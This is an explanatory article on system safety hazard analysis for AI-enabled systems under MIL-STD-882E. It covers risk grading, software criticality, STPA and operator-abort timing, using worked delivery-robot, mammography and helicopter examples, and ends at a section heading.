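# Hazard analysis of AI-enabled systems in operation: human-machine interaction, operation and support

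## How system safety engineering defines and grades risk

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents. Its engineers identify the ways equipment could kill, injure or cause damage, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record who agreed to accept the remaining risk. The governing document for the United States armed forces and their suppliers is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, which covers hardware and software from first design to disposal.

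Some hazards lie in the design, like a tank that can burst. Others appear only when people use the equipment, such as when an operator misreads a display or a technician restores power while a colleague has a hand in the mechanism. Interaction analysis is the search for hazards in the exchanges of information and commands between people and machines. Operating and support hazard analysis is the search for hazards in the activities and procedures of using, maintaining and supporting a system. Both analyses change when the system contains an AI function, meaning a task performed by a component that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk to a defence engineering conference, listed the two analyses among those that AI affects and linked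 them to test data, simulators, training and risk.

### Hazards, mishaps and two delivery robots

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, loss of property or harm to the environment. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. For example, petrol vapour in a closed room is a hazard, a spark from a light switch is a causal factor, and the explosion is the mishap.

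AI functions make these distinctions harder to draw, so an example helps. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), written with Loren Edwards for the US Navy's ordnance safety office, describes a fictional delivery service with parts modelled on real naval research projects. Two identical robots each carry a package to the same person, travelling part of the way in pickup trucks and walking the rest. An AI planning tool has chosen the route and loaded it into each robot as GPS waypoints. At a set distance from the recipient, a switch hands navigation to an image recogniser, a neural network that searches colour and infrared pictures for the recipient's side profile. When it finds a match, another network makes the robot slow down, unfasten the package and hold it out.

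A robot must deliver hazardous, valuable packages on a street full of people, some of whom look much like the recipient from the side. The mishap is delivery to the wrong person, and the hazard is a robot ready to release a dangerous package among lookalikes. One of the many causal factors is the training data. The developers have plenty of synthetic pictures to train the recogniser on but few real ones, and even the rain and background buildings are synthetic. Another is timing, because the recipient will not wait for a second delivery, and a robot that arrives late may find that the recipient has left and a similar person is standing there. The team also counted package theft as a safety matter, though engineers would normally leave it to security, because they wanted to examine how the recogniser would handle a thief.

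Nagy and Sivapragasam published after they had finished analysing the design but before they had finished building the robots. Analysts can therefore reason about the robots' structure, but they have no measured error rates.

### The risk matrix

Risk combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen. The Department of Defense grades severity in four categories:

- Catastrophic (1): a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
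- Critical (2): a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal (3): an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible (4): anything less.

The scale's highest category starts at a single death, so a mishap that kills one person falls in the same category as one that kills a thousand.

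Probability has six levels, and the two scales together give the risk level.

| Probability level | Over the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
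| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Analysts write each cell as a code, so that 1A means a catastrophic mishap that happens frequently. For the robots, only the first severity column applies. In that column, a wrong delivery is a High risk at probability levels A to C and Serious at level D. Even at level E, which generally means a probability of less than one in a million, the risk is Medium rather than Low. Only level F removes the risk. It applies when the hazard no longer exists, and the Department does not accept any amount of training, warnings or protective equipment as a way to reach it.

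The Department prefers measured frequencies to verbal judgement where representative data exist. For an AI function, the most readily available figure is an error rate per decision, which is not yet the kind of probability used in the table. Suppose the recogniser picks the wrong person once in 100,000 deliveries, and that its errors are independent. A robot that makes 10,000 deliveries in its life then has nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong delivery, and a hundred such robots will make about ten wrong deliveries in total. The grade therefore depends on both how often people use the system and how accurate it is. The standard has a separate set of descriptions for a whole fleet, and every programme must record the numbers it assigns to the verbal descriptions.

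### The order of precedence

After engineers grade a hazard, they choose measures against it. The Department ranks the types of measure by effectiveness. The examples below apply these measures to the robots and do not come from the Navy study.

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material. Robots that carried only harmless goods could deliver to the wrong person without hurting anyone.
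2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less severe or less likely. A smaller quantity in each package would do less harm.
3. Add engineered features or devices, which interrupt the course of events leading to the mishap. The package could have a lock that opens only with a code the recipient holds.
4. Provide warning devices. The robot could alert an operator when two people in view resemble the recipient.
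5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An operator could have instructions to compare the robot's picture with a photograph before each release.

Engineers move down the list only when the higher steps are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. They should avoid using the fifth step alone when the mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical. A weakness of the ranking is that feasibility depends partly on money. The aim is the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a programme short of money can judge many of the higher steps infeasible.

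A common response to worries about AI is to have a person watch it. If the operator has only training and a checklist, this safeguard ranks lowest, however good the training. Adding an alarm raises it one level. A lock that physically holds the package until the operator consents ranks higher still because it is an engineered device, but it stops a wrong delivery only if the operator notices that the delivery is wrong.

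### Grading software by its authority

The risk matrix works well for a pump because thousands of pumps of the same model are in use, and an engineer can count how many fail. A software function usually exists for only one application, so engineers have no comparable set of failures to count, and the Department calls the probability of its failure "difficult at best" to determine. For software, analysts therefore combine severity with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, instead of with probability.

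A learned recogniser's measured error rate depends on the test data, as Nagy and Sivapragasam point out. Developers can test the recogniser on as many pictures as they like, but a rate measured on synthetic pictures is a poor guide to how often it will err on a wet street full of objects that resemble its target.

Five software control categories grade the amount of control the software has. The category and the severity together determine the software criticality index, shown in the four right-hand columns.

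| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
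| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

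The index sets the level-of-rigor tasks, which are the minimum analysis and testing that engineers must do before they can assess what the software adds to the risk. It is not itself a risk level, though it looks like one. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks.

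If nobody can stop the robot once the recogniser has taken over, the recogniser falls in category 1. A wrong delivery is Catastrophic, so the recogniser's index is 1. Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in this part of the procedure, because severity, category and index are the same whether or not the function uses AI. The tasks required at index 1 are harder to apply to AI. One usual way of analysing code at this index is to show that each condition in the program's branching logic can change the outcome by itself, but a trained network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, not on branches that a reviewer can follow. Testing every possible input instead would take far too long, even for a small system. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the full set of tasks would probably be impossible to complete for an AI function at this index, in which case the programme has to document a High contribution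 to risk.

They propose giving the AI function less authority. Moving it to category 2 doesn't help, because a Catastrophic mishap still yields index 1. Category 4 is unavailable because it covers only "safety-related" information, a term the Department uses only for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. That leaves category 3, where the index becomes 2 and code analysis is no longer required.

Having a person press "release" at the end of the chain meets category 3's condition that another controller must complete the command, but the category also assumes redundant sources of safety information. An operator who sees only the recogniser's picture has one source, which may be wrong, so on a plain reading that arrangement is closer to category 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge that in many applications the AI is the only part of the system that examines the data. Index 2 does not resolve the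 original difficulty either, because it still requires an analysis of the design. One of the open questions the team collected is what analysing a design means when the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

They also propose a test for deciding which functions need this extra attention. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, and another if they built it from only a sample of the population it will be used on. A function with at least one point needs the extra attention. The test is deliberately broad (a straight line fitted to a scatter of measurements would score) because the next step is to ask whether ordinary code could do the job. If it could not, the developers must explain in writing why the function has to act on its own, and whether a person or conventional technology could check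 it. Nagy and Sivapragasam would rather keep machine learning out of critical functions.

### Which revision is in force

The 2012 standard contains no guidance on AI. Air Force Materiel Command, which prepares the document, drafted revision F in January 2021. In the cover letter, the command called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning and explained that hazard analysis for software had assumed deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. According to Green, the draft brought AI into the software assurance process and defined some safety tasks for contractors. Its central pieces, a criticality matrix and a criticality index for AI, were still under development. In August 2023 the possible additions included a level-of-rigor task for AI, a plan for managing safety data, an enhanced functional hazard analysis, and changes to the other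 hazard analysis tasks to cover AI.

The Department of Defense published Change 1 to revision E of MIL-STD-882 on 27 September 2023, and revision F had not appeared by mid-2026. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is a catalogue entry that traces the standard back to 1969. In June 2026 it still listed Change 1 as active and most current, with no revision F. A safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, also cites MIL-STD-882E.

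Change 1 was written to incorporate the Pentagon's policy on reducing harm to civilians and does not concern AI. Hales (2023) lists the edits in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*: a definition of civilian harm, additions to the foreword and to the examples of system requirements, updated references to the instructions that name who may accept risk, firmer contractual language in paragraph 4.1 and a tidier paragraph 4.2. None of these edits changes the matrices, the order of precedence or the analysis tasks, so those parts keep their 2012 wording.

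Federal agencies must consider industry standards before writing their own, so a working group chartered in September 2021 first looked for a replacement for MIL-STD-882E. It identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people. The group then examined the faults of 882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported 62 gaps in the standard. If the working group recommends a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves it, the Air Force will prepare revision F in increments, followed by revision G.

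The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, has developed an introductory online course on AI and system safety. DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *Workforce Development* that the course is based on 882E with Change 1 and on separate guidance on level of rigor for machine learning, and that its syllabus includes a criticality index for AI functions. Green mentions a set of guidelines by Nagy with fourteen tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. In practice, then, engineers use the 2012 tables to grade the function and take the AI-specific work from documents outside the standard.

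### The sequence of analyses

Hazard analysis proceeds in stages, most of which are numbered tasks in the standard. Early in development, the contractor compiles a preliminary hazard list (Task 201) from accident reports and the records of similar systems. In the preliminary hazard analysis (Task 202), the contractor gives each hazard an initial risk grade and proposes measures against it. This analysis already covers software commands that are unintended, missing, mistimed or of the wrong magnitude.

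In functional hazard analysis (Task 208), analysts examine each function the system must perform and ask what would happen if it went wrong. Engineers need the results early, despite the task's later number, because the analysis is the main source of software control categories and criticality indices. In Task 203, analysts turn the hazards found so far into design requirements.

Subsystem hazard analysis (Task 204) then examines the individual components, and covers hazards such as a recogniser mistaking a bystander for the recipient. System hazard analysis (Task 205) examines how the components work together, and can find hazards even when no component has failed. Suppose both robots walk safely and both recognisers perform as their designers expected, but one robot takes a longer route round an obstacle. The first robot delivers, the recipient leaves, and the second robot arrives to find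 only strangers, one of whom looks enough like the recipient for the recogniser to accept. The hazard comes from the timing between the robots, so inspecting either one alone would not reveal it. Operating and support hazard analysis (Task 206) builds on these design analyses and examines the activities and procedures around the finished system.

A contractor must perform a task only if the contract specifies it. If the contract cites the standard without specifying any tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply.

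The standard covers interaction analysis within other tasks and gives it no numbered task of its own. Tasks 204 and 205 require analysts to treat the human as a component of the subsystem and of the system respectively, and Task 206 requires them to treat the human as an element of the total system. All three describe the human as someone who receives inputs and initiates outputs. The general requirements also include human interfaces among the places where analysts must look for hazards, so analysts must examine them even if the contract names no task. The three tasks prescribe no technique, and if the contract does not either, the contractor proposes one for the programme manager's approval.

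## How exchanges between people and AI are analysed for hazards

Contractors can choose from several techniques for finding interaction hazards, most of which follow the same basic procedure. Analysts chart what each person and machine does and when, and mark every point where information or a command passes between them. They ask how each exchange could go wrong, trace the causes and effects, and write a requirement that would prevent the fault or limit the harm. The techniques differ in what analysts draw first, which affects which hazards they are likely to notice.

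### Swimlanes and failure modes

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses swimlane diagrams to look for hazards while the system is still being designed. A swimlane diagram is a flow chart divided into parallel strips, one for each person or machine. An arrow from one strip to another marks an exchange.

Each strip shows the work as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The person and the machine run separate cycles, sometimes at very different speeds. Each must first take in whatever the other sends, so every exchange ends at an "observe" step.

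Analysts then go through general lists of faults and adapt each fault to the application. For information that passes from an AI to a person, Larwood and colleagues offer two lists. One covers the person's intent: the person may use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other covers the machine's behaviour:

- Accuracy: how likely is the system to produce an acceptable output?
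- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the output change when the input stays the same?
- Stability: does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: how does the system handle doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, or collapse?

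A single accuracy figure can hide several of these faults. Suppose the delivery robots' recogniser is right 99 times in 100, but nearly all its errors happen in rain. An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust the recogniser too much when it rains.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional AI that helps air traffic controllers fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller and the AI each work out a landing sequence, and the controller picks one. The analysts examine the arrow that represents the AI's recommendation to the controller and find three possible faults: the recommendation keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or understanding it takes too long.

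The analysts next trace a fault through the diagram to its effects and its causes. If controllers often receive recommendations they cannot understand, they may start to ignore all of them or accept one without understanding it. Possible causes of the confusing recommendations include traffic data at the edge of the design conditions and a scheduler whose answer flips when its inputs change slightly. Designers could have the system warn controllers when it nears the edge of its design conditions, though detecting the edge may be difficult. They could also add a component that ignores small fluctuations to keep the schedule from flipping.

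Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing and leave it to the analyst because systems differ so much. Neither list includes a question about whether the output arrives in time, which is the critical factor for the delivery robots, although they suggest that others could add one.

### Interdependence analysis

In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) look for ways a person could share the work of a learned function, so that the function has less authority and needs less code analysis.

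Interdependence analysis uses a table instead of a flow chart. Analysts break the job into tasks and list the capacities each task requires. They then rate every team member, human or machine, on each capacity. Green means the member can do it, yellow means it can but not with full reliability, orange means it has some capacity but not enough, and red means it has none. The ratings are subjective, as Nagy and Miller acknowledge, but to fill in the table the analyst has to consider every combination of member and capacity. If only one member can provide a capacity, the job has a single point of failure.

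The analyst also records how the members could support each other. The person must be able to see what the machine is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and change what it does (directability). Designers often provide one of these without the others. For example, a live map alone lets an operator observe a robot but not stop it.

Nagy and Miller applied the technique to the delivery robots. The robots' operator has a screen with seven functions: taking manual control, seeing what the robot is doing and who will receive the package, cancelling the delivery, checking the recipient by eye, aborting the operation, changing the required likelihood of success, and replacing a learned method with a conventional one. The table lists 15 capacities and, for most of them, the screen functions that let a person step in.

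The table lists manual control and the visual check for the recogniser. Nagy and Miller conclude that having a person check the recipient's identity through the robot's camera reduces the recogniser's autonomy. They add that this may not be feasible in other systems, which would then have to carry the risk. The cancel and abort functions appear beside several navigation steps and the check on delivery time, but not beside recognising the recipient or handing over the package. The table makes this omission easy to spot. It may be a slip in a worked example, but an operator who sees a wrong match needs a quick way to stop the robot.

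The table shows whether a person could intervene, but not whether the person would notice the problem or have enough time. Nagy and Miller recognise part of this weakness. They call final approval "meaningless" if the user has no grounds for confidence in how the algorithm is handling real conditions. They also accept that an operator who can change the robot's data can introduce errors, and they propose to address this with training, which is in the least effective class of measures in the order of precedence. They say the technique does not completely solve the problem of evaluating learned components in weapons.

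### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. Analysts using STPA therefore look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

They begin by stating the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what sends commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For every command in the diagram, they look for unsafe control actions, which take four forms:

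1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Each entry must state the circumstances in which a command becomes unsafe, because designers would not include one that was always unsafe. The last step is to explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why equipment might fail to carry out a safe command.

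Many explanations involve what the operator believes. Operators act on a mental picture of the equipment and what its automation is doing, and they update it from displays, sounds and their own observations. If the picture is wrong, a decision that seems sensible to the operator can be dangerous.

Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, give an example from the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The helicopter has lost main power and is running on batteries, but the crew leaves too much mission equipment on and may not have time to land safely. The crew may not know that only the batteries are left, because other warnings have hidden the relevant one. Or the crew may know this but have no display of how long the batteries will last. A third possibility is that the crew wants to switch equipment off but cannot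 quickly work out which items are safe to lose. The manuals told crews to disconnect unnecessary equipment without saying which items to choose or how much power each used. A better battery display would help with the second problem but not the third.

### Analysing the "abort delivery" command

Nagy and Miller give the robots' operator an abort function but do not analyse it with STPA. The following example applies STPA to that function and assumes design details where their description gives none.

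The loss is the death or injury of someone who receives a dangerous package by mistake, and the hazard is again a robot ready to release the package among lookalikes. In the control structure, the operator sends "abort delivery" over a radio link to the robot's controller, which directs the legs and arms. The operator's screen shows the camera picture, the recogniser's match and the robot's position. The recogniser can also start the release, so two controllers have authority over the same package.

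| Form of unsafe control action | What happens | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The operator sends no abort while the robot approaches a stranger | The screen shows only the recogniser's match, and the operator believes it | Show a photograph of the recipient beside the live picture |
| Creates a hazard | The operator aborts a correct delivery, the recipient leaves, and the robot stands among strangers with the package | The operator confuses the pictures from the two robots | Put each robot's abort button on its own picture |
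| Badly timed | The abort arrives after the robot has handed over the package | The operator believes the robot is still following its GPS route and has some way to go | Sound an alert when the recogniser takes over, and show the time left before release |
| Wrong duration | The robot stops briefly, then resumes its approach to the same stranger | The operator believes an abort is permanent, but the software treats it as a pause | Keep the robot stopped until the operator sends a separate command to resume |

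The second row shows that stopping is not always safe. Designers who treat "abort" as harmless may make the button so easy to press that it creates a different hazard. The robot therefore needs to enter a safe state after an abort, for example by keeping the package locked and walking to a guarded place.

Analysts must also consider an abort that the operator sends correctly but the robot does not carry out. The radio link may drop the message, or the legs may stop while the arms keep holding out the package. If the screen displays "aborted" as soon as someone presses the button, the operator may not notice the failure. A suitable requirement is that the screen confirm the abort only after the robot reports that its legs and arms have both stopped.

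### Whether the operator has enough time

Better displays alone may not remove a cause of the badly timed abort in the table. If the recogniser selects the wrong person when the robot is 20 m away, and the robot walks at 1.5 m/s, it reaches that person in 20 ÷ 1.5 = 13.3 seconds. The times below are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Notice that the robot has selected someone | 4 s |
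| Examine the image | 6 s |
| Decide to abort | 2 s |
| Delay on the radio link, in both directions | 2 s |
| Total | 14 s |

The abort takes effect 0.7 seconds after the robot arrives, although the operator has made no mistake. The time needed to unfasten the package would give the operator slightly longer, but the time needed to stop the robot would use up some of that extra time. Engineers need to measure both. They also need to know how long slow responses take, because a time budget based on averages would fail in many cases where the operator was slower than average.

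The problem is worse with two robots, because if both select someone at once, an operator who handles them one at a time needs another eight seconds to examine the second image and decide, for a total of 22 seconds. Drysdale and co-authors applied STPA to a model of one operator supervising several drones. They explain that automation handles low-level control in such arrangements because human attention is limited, and that earlier hazard analyses had largely neglected this kind of supervision.

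*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly argues that, with AI in general, unsafe control actions involving timing or duration may be especially hard to prevent when the AI works faster than the person controlling it. In *Proactive Design and System Development*, an article for the US Army's Combat Readiness Center, St. James (2022) argues that designers must give operators the means to recognise an error and enough time to correct it.

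Engineers could make the robot walk the last 20 m at 1 m/s, which would take 20 seconds, enough for one robot but not for two. They could have the recogniser choose from farther away, but the person would look smaller in the picture, and both the recogniser and the operator might make more errors. They could also have the robot stop short of the person and wait for the operator's consent. This removes the deadline for preventing a wrong delivery, though the recipient may leave during the wait.

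The time budget also affects the recogniser's software control category. A programme can claim category 2 on the basis of operator intervention only if the operator has time to intervene safely. Here the budget is 14 seconds and only 13.3 are available, so if the operator is the only safeguard, the recogniser belongs in category 1.

For a Critical mishap, this change moves the software criticality index from 2 to 1, so engineers must add code analysis. For a Catastrophic mishap, such as a wrong delivery, the index is 1 in both categories, so the required tasks stay the same even though the only safeguard has failed. Analysts should therefore record the lack of time as a cause of the hazard and not rely on the index to show it.

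Giving the operator more time does not lower the index for a Catastrophic mishap either. Only a true category 3 design, with redundant and independent safeguards, lowers it. For example, the robot could wait for the operator's consent and keep the package locked until the recipient enters a passcode. The operator's judgement and the passcode rely on different evidence, so a lookalike who deceived the operator still could not open the lock. Nagy and Miller argue that human involvement removes the need for code analysis. For the most severe mishaps, their argument therefore holds only if that involvement results in a design like this.

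### A robot that assists with mammograms

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. Some patients lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions themselves, and staff cannot support them because of the radiation. The prototype, MammoBot, has two arms guided by thermal images and force sensors. A radiographer supervises it, while the patient may be encountering a robot for the first time.

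The team charted the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, robot engineers and people with experience of limited mobility, and consulted a charity for people with spinal injuries. Computer scientists and legal experts also took part in the hazard analysis. The chart has eight main stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. It labels each stage as automated, manual or shared, and shows the conditions that must hold before the next can begin.

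The team then used two techniques, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) and STPA. In SHARD, analysts apply five guide words to each step: omission, commission (doing something without a valid reason), early, late and value (a wrong quantity or piece of information). The team found 77 possible deviations this way and rated 33 of them High, meaning that they had a credible path to patient harm, unsafe movement or unintended exposure. It applied STPA only to people's actions and found 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of them High. It also listed seven errors that could happen at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much or acting before the system is ready.

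The results were more useful because the analysis separated the radiographer from the patient instead of treating both as "users". Radiographers' errors mostly involved timing, attention and misreading the system. Patients' errors came from discomfort, unexpected movement, misunderstanding and difficulty communicating. A clearer screen might help a radiographer who approves a posture before the patient has settled, but it would not help a patient who is in pain and cannot easily say so.

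The findings about stopping the robot closely resemble the "abort delivery" example. The system may fail to recognise a request to stop, respond too slowly or stop only some of the motors, and the team rated all three High. It rated an accidental stop Low, because the robot enters a protective stop and the main effect is an interruption. An accidental stop could be much more serious for a delivery robot left on a street with a dangerous package, so analysts who borrow a list of faults from another system have to rate the faults again.

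The team refined all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. For example, the robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command within one second. Under the revised requirement, a command takes effect only after the safety conditions are met, and the one-second limit starts then. Stop requests must use a high-priority channel that works whatever the state of the screen. After an interruption, the robot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned movement before it continues.

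Stefanakos and colleagues based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement. They have not yet tested whether the new requirements prevent the errors in practice, but they plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials. Some of the requirements could create further hazards, since more confirmations keep the patient in an uncomfortable position for longer.

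### The Army's use of STPA on aircraft

Abrecht and colleagues studied the warnings connected with the UH-60MU's electrical and flight control systems. They identified 126 unsafe control actions, 68 of them in exchanges between the crew and the cockpit controls and displays. The rest arose between automatic systems, or between those systems and the aircraft's equipment. Software can generate the full list of possible unsafe control actions from the control diagram, but people have to judge which ones are realistic and dangerous.

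Abrecht and colleagues argue that STPA complies with MIL-STD-882E and meets all the requirements of a system hazard analysis. However, STPA does not grade probability, and they reject assigning probabilities to human decisions and software. A programme that uses STPA must therefore obtain its risk grades another way.

The Army later tried the technique on its plans for future helicopters and the drones that would work with them. Mutuel reports in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, that analysts found missing interfaces and produced test cases covering several disciplines. They began by listing everyone with something to lose, including commanders, aircrew, drone operators, maintenance staff, ground troops, instructors and noncombatants. A list this broad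 can reveal exchanges that cockpit designers would miss, such as those between an aircraft's crew and its drones' ground operators.

One aircraft in these plans was the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft. *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022) describes how Bell, the aircraft's developer, combined STPA with MIL-STD-882E and civil aviation practices. The Army cancelled the programme in February 2024, so there will be no fleet accident records to test the analysis against.

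Mutuel does not count the hazards found or compare STPA with another technique, so the trial is evidence that STPA is usable on such a system, but not that it is better than other techniques. The lessons are mostly about the team, which needs an experienced facilitator, members from several disciplines, and representatives of those who operate, maintain, engineer and teach the system. Mutuel concludes that analyses of this kind are promising but "not a complete solution" for AI.

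### How much different methods and analysts find

Abrecht and colleagues compared their STPA analysis of the UH-60MU helicopter with an earlier analysis by another group, which had used traditional methods that focus on failures. They report that STPA identified every hazard in the earlier analysis associated with the systems they studied, plus many additional causes. For example, the other group recorded that a faulty auxiliary power unit could disable the equipment that keeps ice off the rotor blades. Using STPA, Abrecht and colleagues also found that the crew might never switch on a working unit because they did not know the equipment needed it.

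This evidence has two weaknesses. Leveson, who created STPA, is one of the study's authors. Also, one analysis lists failures while the other lists unsafe commands and the reasons for them, and Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the results cannot all be compared one to one.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students used STPA and two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), on the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In fault tree analysis, analysts start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In FMEA, they start from each component and work out what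 would happen if it failed.

The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. They found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment measured the number of requirements, not their importance. The students had little or no experience of the techniques, so experts might work faster and might also find more requirements with the older techniques.

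A more detailed version of STPA shows the same trade-off. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, in which analysts also examine how developers build a learned component and what happens inside it. In that paper's own comparison, DeepSTPA produced a more comprehensive set of hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA, but was more complex and took more time.

Different analysts can also reach different results with the same method. Diemert and Weber, in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), point out that the control diagram depends on the analyst's perspective and that the rest of the analysis depends on the diagram. They provide a reference diagram and a minimum set of questions to reduce the variation, but do not test whether independent analysts using them reach the same results.

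Evidence from medicine is also limited. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs, and noted that earlier research had found some methods unreliable. Such comparisons are uncommon in radiation therapy. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies used a single method and only 12 used two. FMEA was the method in 48 of them.

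A programme can estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed by asking two teams to work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is about 60, and the teams' combined list of 50 is missing about ten. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

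### Whether to analyse the person and the AI together

Engineers disagree about whether they can analyse the AI and the operator separately. Separate analysis is simpler because developers can test a recogniser on millions of pictures without asking an operator to look at each one, and specialists in human error can study the operator with methods they already know.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, defends much of this approach for nuclear power. If engineers strictly limit an AI controller's inputs and outputs, they can test it for its intended use, and conventional safety systems can handle the consequences if it fails. Bye also argues that AI may not create kinds of human error beyond those already known from automation, because these errors depend on the person's role, not on how the technology works inside. If so, human reliability analysis methods that start from the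 person would still apply. Bye still wants engineers to define the operator's role at the start and to test the person and the AI together in simulated conditions.

People and AI are analysed as one system because the parts can each work correctly and still cause an accident together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* makes this argument about AI components that behave exactly as their developers trained them. In the time budget example, an operator who takes 12 seconds to find and reject a wrong match may pass an accuracy test, and a robot that walks at 1.5 m/s may meet its specification. Analysts find the problem only when they add the radio delay to the operator's 12 seconds and compare the total with the robot's arrival time.

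Combining separate error rates can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the recogniser selects the wrong person once in 1,000 deliveries and the operator misses one wrong match in ten during a test. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong delivery in 10,000. This is correct only if the operator is as likely to catch the recogniser's actual mistakes as the wrong matches in the test. Both may mistake a close lookalike for the right person. If the operator misses half of the recogniser's mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000, five times higher. Operators may also become less watchful when an AI is nearly always right, so the recogniser's accuracy can affect the share of errors they miss.

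The design of the system can reduce the need for a joint analysis. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling. Operators can use the forecast to act early, but a separate conventional system shuts down the refuelling automatically if the gas reaches a dangerous concentration. The paper cites other researchers who argue that engineers should start from the whole system rather than the AI alone, and its own design does so. As a result, the final protection does not depend on the forecast or on the operator's response to it, so engineers can largely assess the AI by itself.

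The delivery robot has no such protection if its only safeguard is an operator with an abort button. The safety claim then depends on whether this operator can catch this recogniser's mistakes in time, and testing the operator and the recogniser separately is not enough to establish that.

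## How operation, maintenance and support are analysed for hazards

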